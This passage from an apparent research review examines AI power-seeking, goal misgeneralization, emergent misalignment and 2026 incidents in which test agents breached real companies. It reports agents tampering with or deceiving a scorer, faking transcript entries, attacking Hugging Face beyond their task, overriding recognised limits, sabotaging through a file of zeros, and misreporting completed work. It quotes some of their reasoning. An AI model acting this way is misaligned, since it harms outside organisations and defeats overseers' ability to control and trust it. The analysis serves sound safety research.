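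Researchers disagree about whether good examples have to come early. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each reflection, an AI assistant commented on the preceding text in light of a set of principles. A model with 3 billion parameters made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added text when it was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, but not when they were added only at the end.

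The two studies used different kinds of text and different questions, which may explain the disagreement. Examples of AI systems in dangerous situations might be enough to teach a model to recognise the good option in similar situations, even late in training. Values that carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas might need more time to develop. Minder and colleagues also found that early reflections helped less if later training did not match the character those reflections described.

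Training on text also has limited effect when the text contradicts something a model has already learned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented exploiting flaws in a scoring system as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of such exploits, but they still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to use them. The documents changed what the models said more than how later training affected them.

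### Telling copied power-seeking from goal-driven power-seeking

Experiments on training text can show where a tendency came from. To test whether a model chooses power-seeking actions for their consequences, researchers have to change the consequences and keep the rest of the situation as similar as possible.

Researchers could add an email showing that the board made the decision and Kyle cannot reverse it. The affair and the deadline would remain, but blackmail would no longer help. Separately, they could remove the details that make the scenario read like a thriller and give Alex an equally effective but dull way to stay in operation, such as changing the renewal date on a software licence. Combining these changes gives four versions of the test. The table shows invented rates of resistance for three kinds of model.

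| Kind of model | Thriller, resistance could work | Thriller, resistance can't work | Dull, resistance could work | Dull, resistance can't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a familiar response | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Always wants to stay in operation, and plans | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Takes on that aim from the story, then plans | 40% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The model in the last row shows that a model can be both "copied" and "goal-driven". It gets its aim from the story but works out for itself how to achieve it. In most situations it would be as harmless as the first model, but once a story gave it the aim, it would be as resourceful as the second.

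To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in such a test, researchers would need about 350 runs of each version, far more than the 20 or 60 in some of the experiments above. They would also have to confirm that the model had understood that resistance couldn't work, since a planner that missed the email from the board would still send the threat.

Existing experiments on incentives are hard to interpret. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) tested somewhat older models in 400 scenarios that gave them opportunities to pursue unauthorised aims secretly. Adding pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, raised the rate of this scheming by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised it from 22–32% to about 74–81% in the four models for which the paper gives figures. But these goals already involved seeking power. One was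 to secure lasting access and become hard to remove, so a model that pursued it was partly following instructions.

The absolute rates in that study also call for caution. Measured against human labels, its automated judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and perfect recall. Those figures are consistent only if the judge labelled every transcript in the comparison as scheming, including the roughly 17% that people had labelled as not scheming.

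Another test is to put an obstacle in the model's way. Suppose Kyle replies that he has already told his wife about the affair. A model following a script might repeat the threat, or back down as a beaten villain would. A model that had the goal of staying in operation would look for another way to achieve it, and should do so even if no story or manual describes the obstacle.

Gemini's file of zeros is the closest example in these studies. Gemini rejected the obvious method because of what the team would do next, then found one that depended on details of a particular program. It could have learned the aim from stories about sabotage, but probably not this plan. However, finding out how a program loads its files is a common step in fixing software, so Gemini may have drawn some of the plan from routines it had learned for ordinary work. The example is also a single transcript, which the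 researchers selected because it was so clear.

Researchers can remove story cues by placing the same opportunity in ordinary work. Elstner summarises a study in which AI agents in four realistic settings almost never schemed to preserve themselves or gain resources. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Added text written to encourage independence and determination could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real products rarely did. In one case, removing one tool reduced scheming from 59% to 7%.

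This pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong, constant desire for power, although the missing tool may have been the one the agent needed for its scheme. The pattern fits a model that adopts that aim only when its instructions or surroundings suggest it. Together with Gemini's sabotage, this makes the last row of the table the most plausible of the three for some current models, but none of these experiments ran all four versions on the same model. If that row is right, better training text could make models adopt dangerous aims much less often, but a model that did adopt one would be no less capable of pursuing it.

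## Experiments on what learned routines do in unfamiliar situations

Developers can train and test a model only on situations they think of, but users will eventually put it in others. Its behavior there depends on how its training generalizes, and this generalization can go wrong in two ways.

### Losing competence or losing the aim

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes capability failures, in which a system stops doing anything sensible, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong aim. Suppose a company's AI assistant has to negotiate with suppliers in an industry it knows nothing about. If its competence fails, it might send muddled offers that nobody accepts. But if quick deals were usually good deals in its training, it might negotiate skilfully for quick signatures and commit the company to terrible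 terms.

The second failure is usually the more dangerous. People soon notice muddled offers, but they can mistake a signed contract for a success until somebody reads the terms. A competent system can also get past obstacles, including people who object. Langosco and colleagues point out that it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent system can only cause accidents.

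Accidents can still be serious when a system does dangerous work and people rely on it. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 language models on drug safety. When the usual guideline gave the right answer, the models were right 63.6% of the time on average. When a fact about the patient changed the answer, their accuracy fell to 45.1%, and every model did worse. They were right 57.7% of the time when the fact made a warning necessary, but only 37.1% of the time when it made the usual warning unnecessary. A missing warning could kill a patient and a needless one could deny a patient an effective treatment, and a model could make either mistake without having a wrong goal.

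### Does rarity predict failure?

Cunningham's lookup-table theory, which ties a model's success to how closely a task resembles its training data, is mainly about capability failures. He bases it on the claims that language models have more training data than people and are worse at generalising from it. In his chess example, changing a rule may make the game only slightly harder, but it makes the game very different from the training data.

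Cunningham also uses the theory to explain why models fail at long tasks, which are more likely to contain a rare step. If each step has a 2% chance of being rare, a ten-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one rare step, and a hundred-step task has an 87% chance.

He reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested the idea. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules of chess fixed and varied how familiar the positions were. They asked models for the best move in 500 positions of each kind, with as little written reasoning as each model's settings allowed. The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move.

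| Kind of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in games between strong players | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached by ten random moves on each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules about legal moves are the same in random positions, though these may be harder to play well, so the rise in illegal moves is good evidence that these models had not fully learned the rules. Gemini's results are cleaner than Claude's, because nearly half of the moves counted as illegal for Claude were answers in invalid notation. However, Pleiss and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they read the moves in a second notation.

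Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting to moderate cut the value it lost per move by 77% in common positions and 65% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the ratio of its losses in random positions to those in common positions rose from about 16 to about 25. But the absolute gap between those losses shrank by almost two thirds, so reasoning did much more than help the model recall familiar positions.

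The other half of Cunningham's claim, that familiarity is enough for success, looks weaker. Ordinary chess is common in training data, yet *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that many models cannot consistently beat a player who moves at random. A defender could reply that most games soon reach positions nobody has seen before, but would then need a way to decide in advance which tasks count as similar.

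Programming gives a sharper test because the same problem can be set in a common language or a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with several attempts and error messages. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and about 340 times as many public code repositories are tagged Python as Brainfuck.

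In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) repeated the test on four of the languages with agents that could edit files and run code. GPT-5.4's results on the Brainfuck problems changed greatly.

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer, with the language's documentation | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 6.2% |
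| Agent with unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Agent free to write programs that generate Brainfuck | 98.8% |

The successful agents often wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program. This fits Cunningham's concession that models can solve a rare task by splitting it into common ones. But the agents had to find a useful way to split the task, and weaker agents could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score stayed at 12 out of 80 Brainfuck problems when it was given written advice on the method, but rose to 64 when it was given ready-made Python tools.

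Rarity also predicted little about which obscure languages the agents found hardest. Whitespace has far fewer public repositories than Brainfuck, but the six agents solved an average of 84% of the Whitespace problems and 35% of the Brainfuck ones.

In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to Cunningham's altered chess by changing 20 classical scientific laws, for example by giving a formula a different exponent. They showed models four measurements and asked for the formula. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 66.7% of runs with the original laws and in none of the runs with the altered ones.

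When Zhao and colleagues gave Astra the original and altered formulas and asked which one applied, it succeeded in 81.7% of runs with the original laws and 88.3% with the altered ones. It could evidently accept that a well-known law was false, although they suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting altered ones. Coming up with an unfamiliar formula was harder, and four measurements may not be enough to identify one. When models could choose their own experiments, the best score on the altered laws rose to only 1.7%, though strong models often fitted a close approximation, which did not count as exact.

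Training can also make a model more sensitive to new rules. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) tested a narrow decision-making model on pairs of rules that differed in one clause. The original model chose correctly for both rules in 30% of pairs. After training on other similar pairs, it did so in 98.7%. It was less reliable, at 73%, when it had to combine an exception with a numerical threshold. Similar training might teach the assistant to tell apart the two emails about the supplier contract, but only if its developers thought to include such pairs.

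Rarity therefore predicts models' errors in a single quick answer fairly well, but it is a much poorer guide to what an agent can do with tools and time. A company could not count on a computer system's unfamiliarity to keep out an agent that was trying to get in.

### The agent that collected keys

If a system stays competent in a new situation, we cannot tell what aim it will pursue from how rare the situation is. Langosco and colleagues presented the best-known demonstrations of this problem at a conference in 2022, using small networks that learned to play video games.

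In one game, the agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In these, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

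Suppose a maze has 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that values only chests should collect all 3 keys and open 3 chests, and an agent that also values keys will do much the same. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent needs only 3 keys, while the second will collect all 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) confirms that the two agents would behave almost identically in most mazes of the first kind but differently in most mazes of the second. More tests on mazes like those in training would therefore have made developers more confident without revealing that the agent also valued keys.

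### A stored routine or an internal goal

We could say that the agent wanted keys, or that it had a routine for moving towards anything that looked like a key. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for goal-directed behaviour, but it does not separate these two explanations. It compares how probable a path *τ* is if an agent is pursuing some reward function *R* with how probable it is if a "device" is following some fixed policy *d*:

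P(*τ* | agent) = Σ P(*τ* | *R*) P(*R*), summed over reward functions

P(*τ* | device) = Σ P(*τ* | *d*) P(*d*), summed over policies.

The researchers count a system as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its paths are more probable under the agent formula than under the device formula. In a simple grid, a path to where the goal had been in training was several million times more probable under the agent formula. When a system had memorised one route and got stuck after starting from a different place, the device formula fitted better.

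The test shows only that a goal describes the behaviour well. A routine that always steps towards the nearest key would also pass. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they do not show their agents had learned an internal optimisation process.

The game showed pictures of the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. This favours the view that the agent had learned a routine, because we would expect it from a response to the appearance of keys. But an agent with a goal and a poor understanding of the screen might do the same.

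Researchers trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Its network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, it reached the wall 114 times and kept running right each time, although the reward estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to identify a single goal inside the network.

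In these games, the harm is the same under either explanation, but it could differ for an assistant. Suppose passwords were scarce in the assistant's training and helped with many tasks, so it learned to save every one it found. In a company with thousands of passwords, it might gain access to nearly everything. This would be power-seeking as defined here, whether or not the assistant aimed for power. Anyone who broke into the assistant would also gain all that access.

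The reason the assistant saves passwords matters when the company tries to take them away. If saving them is a routine, the assistant will probably give them up and then save the next ones it sees. If it values having them and can plan, it might hide copies first. A routine is easier to correct in this case, but it can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

### Does broad training solve the problem?

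Thorstad argues that goal misgeneralization becomes narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, much as it does in people. A simple game-playing agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but a model trained on text about almost every area of human knowledge is much less likely to do so. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it explained why that would be a bad strategy. He adds that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

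The CoinRun results partly support him. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. But the levels already varied a lot in layout and obstacles, and this had not prevented the mistake. Variation that separated the coin from the end of the level did help, but developers can add it only after they have thought of the substitute aim.

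GPT-4o's explanation is weaker evidence because a model can explain a mistake and still make it. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment sometimes picked up a key it had no use for.

Emergent misalignment is a more serious problem for Thorstad's reply because it occurs in broadly trained models. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

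Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Versions trained on good advice did not become misaligned in this way.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. When a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in one subject, the model became misaligned in others too. The grader gave only a score, with no examples of villainous behaviour to copy, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already in the model.

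The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between experiments. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes misaligned answers in Qwen2.5 models as infrequent but broad in content.

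The effect also depends on the kind of bad training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. They also completely reversed the effect of the insecure code with 200 harmless training examples.

Broad training did not prevent these errors, and it may be why they spread so far. A network trained only on mazes has no concept of a villain to apply to banking. But Thorstad's point about scale still holds, because giving malicious answers is very different from pursuing power for months. Researchers also produced most of these cases by deliberately training models on bad examples.

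### Why bad behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, or characters, that a model learned in pretraining. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with misaligned characters. Strengthening one of them, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

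Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of persona features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful AI or human agents. This supports the imitation argument, although finding text that matches a feature does not prove that the feature came from it.

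Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation and think misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how close the original model's activations were to its activations on that data. The closer they were, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

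The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

When ordinary models were instructed to act evil, there was almost no average correlation between distance and maliciousness, which was presented as evidence against personas. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence about personas in general. The two explanations are also compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous persona that then appears more readily on prompts resembling the training data.

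Both explanations conflict with the simplest version of lookup, in which learning one bad answer affects only nearly identical questions. They fit a broader version, in which a model matches situations by features such as "advice that hurts the person asking". A developer who compared only the wording of the questions would miss these shared features.

### Checking routines one at a time

Emergent misalignment is a problem for niplav's hope of checking and repairing circuits individually, because changing one routine can affect others. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training a model on car maintenance also changed its answers about making money. After every round of training, developers would have to recheck even the routines that the new data didn't cover.

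Removing a pattern can also backfire, since a repair that works for one version of a model may make another version worse. Li and colleagues removed a direction associated with misalignment from the activations of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they removed a direction found in a version trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

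One advantage of shared causes is that they could give developers fewer things to monitor. The toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and its activity sometimes signalled a problem before the test questions revealed any misbehaviour. Checking such features after each round of training would take much less work than checking every routine. Li and colleagues' results suggest that developers would need to look for the right features again when the training data changed.

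### Are failures easier to predict if they cluster?

If a system fails mainly in unfamiliar situations, developers can predict many of its failures by measuring familiarity. But they also need to know how often those situations will occur. Suppose a fraction *u* of the positions a chess program meets are as strange as the random ones above, and the rest are common. With Gemini's results, the overall rate of illegal moves would be

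0.2% × (1 − *u*) + 51.6% × *u*.

A test on common positions alone would give an illegal-move rate of 0.2%. If 1% of positions were strange, the rate would be 0.7%, and almost three quarters of the illegal moves would come from that 1%. If 10% were strange, the rate would be 5.3%, more than 25 times the test result, even though the model was the same.

What is familiar to a model may also differ from what people would expect. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to a question, the maliciousness score varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes. A more detailed measure predicted them moderately well, but the researchers had to fit it to answers from the misaligned model, so they could not have used it before training.

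To address capability failures, developers can test strange cases and make a system ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. They should run each case many times, since models often fail differently on each attempt.

Familiarity is less useful for predicting a wrong aim. It can help a tester decide where to look, but a tester who saw only mazes with few keys would have no reason to expect an agent to hoard them. More tests in such mazes would not help, because an agent would pass them with either the intended aim or the wrong one.

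Developers who know a planner's aim can often predict what it will try to do in a new situation, but they cannot predict the behavior of a collection of routines this way. However, a planner may deliberately hide its aim during tests, which a lookup-like system cannot do. Lookup-like competence therefore makes ordinary test results a worse guide to new situations, but it gives developers a better chance of finding failures if they test under sufficiently varied and realistic conditions.

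## What incidents with AI agents in 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. Laboratory tests of power-seeking don't show whether a model would behave the same way if the consequences were real. The consequences of these break-ins were real, although some of the agents believed the companies they attacked were part of an exercise.

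A report on an incident with AI agents can establish what the agents did, in what order, and what damage they caused. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents would do the same, because investigators examine runs in which something went wrong and seldom count those in which an agent had the same opportunity and didn't take it. Investigators also have trouble explaining the behaviour, because they see it under only one set of conditions. To learn whether an agent attacked a company because the attack would help with its task, researchers would have to repeat the situation with that benefit removed.

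### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because the weakness gave no route to the flag.

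METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and 13 July. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

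Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for records of how it worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

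The agents were trying to beat a scorer that read transcripts, but OpenAI had never set one up. They could have passed with the flags they already had.

METR used an AI model to tag the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
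| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Three accounts of the break-in present it as a means to something else. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR points out that many of them already thought their tasks had no solution. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

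METR's evidence about motives has a serious weakness. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found it unreliable and prone to adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigations to answer further questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's six days at OpenAI did not cover either of these.

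### Signs of one routine after another

Many agents had no clear idea how getting into Hugging Face would help them. One of the main coordinators knew that another agent had searched some of the records and found nothing, but thought other records might contain something new. Agents often joined whichever group was busiest without much thought about whether its work would help with their own task. This resembles niplav's description of struggling models, which try one strategy after another.

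Agents also kept inventing the same things. Two of them set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes the second did not copy the first. Copies of one model that share a repertoire of routines should come up with the same ideas in the same situation. But this is only weak evidence of a shared repertoire, because equally able planners facing the same problem might also arrive at the same solution.

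Agents had already used the same software to exchange messages earlier in the summer, and OpenAI erased those messages when it replaced the software on 6 July. Two days later, new agents had built another message board. The agent that founded the main board seems to have repeated the earlier discovery rather than resisted correction by trying to restore what OpenAI had removed. It took hours to discover that it could leave messages there, and it did not know that a smaller board was already running. This is hardly more reassuring for anyone trying to stop the behaviour, since erasing the earlier messages did not prevent it.

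The agents applied their ethical knowledge unevenly. One proposed sending a polite email, from a machine the agents had hacked, to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied. The agents seem to have recognized the email as a familiar kind of wrongdoing but to have come to treat the much larger wrongdoing around it as ordinary work. Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

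### Signs of sustained pursuit

Other parts of the record are hard to describe without mentioning an aim. On 9 July, the founder of the board handed its notes to a new agent that had the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The new agent aimed to make a flag look legitimately captured and to erase the evidence that it had already seen the flag. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to the new agent.

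At least one agent explicitly compared the consequences of its options. It had prepared to interfere with scoring when it submitted its work. It then estimated that the flag it had calculated was more than 90% likely to be right, that interference would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and that the risk of spoiling its own result might exceed 20%. It removed the preparations minutes before submitting. This fits the definition of planning. Written reasoning can misrepresent what drives a model, but in this case the agent changed its action when its estimates changed.

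The agents' false belief about the scorer is also useful evidence. They searched for days because of what they expected to happen after they submitted the flag. If they had only had a routine for submitting any flag they obtained, they would have submitted it on the first evening.

Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One agent tried something that might permanently crash its run, and its transcript ends right afterwards. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, and other agents pressured them. Their volunteering counts against a constant drive to stay in operation, which instrumental convergence would lead us to expect from an agent that cared only about its own task. It could reflect a shared aim or a habit of cooperation, and an OpenAI model trained to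 delegate work to other agents and help them might have either.

The agents were also consistent with one another. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. If we count staying out as a pass, the single-test formula would give an error-incoherence below 0.1. The failures in the hot mess study were much more scattered. However, the agents were reading each other's messages, so these were not independent attempts.

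What the agents tried to conceal suggests a short-term aim. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake some entries in small tests. In the cases METR examined, the agents were always trying to fool the scoring program. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, though it might have missed more careful attempts. An agent with plans beyond the test would have had more reason to hide from people, who could shut it down, than from the scoring program.

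### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found earlier versions of most of this behaviour. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. A third agent had to give a social media post a particular date, but the site had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the date and also received a reward.

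Cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed. In one of these runs, unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but serious cases increased sharply. This pattern resembles the hypothetical routine for gaining access whenever a task stalls, which training strengthens if the scorer seldom catches it. The combination of these behaviours was new in July. OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but they did not foresee that 700 agents would attack another company.

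Getting stuck on a task did seem to trigger the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents that had more room to reason also took part more often.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Such a large drop would be surprising if the agents had a strong aim of their own. It is easier to explain if their aim came from the task and the instructions affected how far they would go to achieve it.

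None of this fully establishes the cause. OpenAI did not train a second model without the faulty rewards to see whether it would behave better, and it has an interest in finding a cause it can fix.

### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests.

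Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
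- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It says the models that knowingly continued did so because they assumed the real systems were part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic also warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, so they can't show that newer models behave better.

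Mythos 5 was persistent. To open an account it needed, it looked for a free phone number, tried several ways to get money for one, and then found a service that did not require it. Instrumental convergence would predict the search for money, even though the goal was only to find a flag in a made-up exercise. Each step was also the kind of troubleshooting that training on long tasks would reward.

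The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents directed at real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical paper, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Out-Law reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

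| Source of the count | Runs | Runs affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Tens of thousands | About 700 | 3.5% or less |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI's tests | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The OpenAI share assumes at least 20,000 agents. It is far below the 90% of long-standing board members who joined the attack, because most agents never found the board. The OpenAI share is more relevant to how often agents get into such a situation, and the 90% figure to what they do once they are in it.

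AISI's share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but we can learn little about the models from this difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of AISI's 19 actions to Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful breaches, and only AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. We also can't tell whether Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing how many runs each model had.

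### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with little human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

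The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. These complaints are about unreliable limits on how the model carried out users' tasks, and none describes an aim that the model brought to them.

The inaccurate reports are harder to interpret. A model might conceal an unauthorised action because it expects the user to object, which would require some planning. Or it might have learned to describe its work as successful because graders rewarded that. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether the false reports were concentrated on forbidden actions or spread evenly over everything the model failed to do. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release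 over deceptive behavior* says the company still had to identify the root cause.

AISI had earlier run a more controlled comparison on GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor, in simulated scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times. Part of the rise could reflect greater skill, since a less able model might have tried and failed. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes identified an action as outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

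Similar reasoning occurs in the other incidents. Agents at OpenAI continued because their peers were doing so, Opus 4.7 sometimes concluded that a real company must be part of the game, and Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. These models could recognise a limit, but they often put finishing the task ahead of it.

### How long the aims lasted

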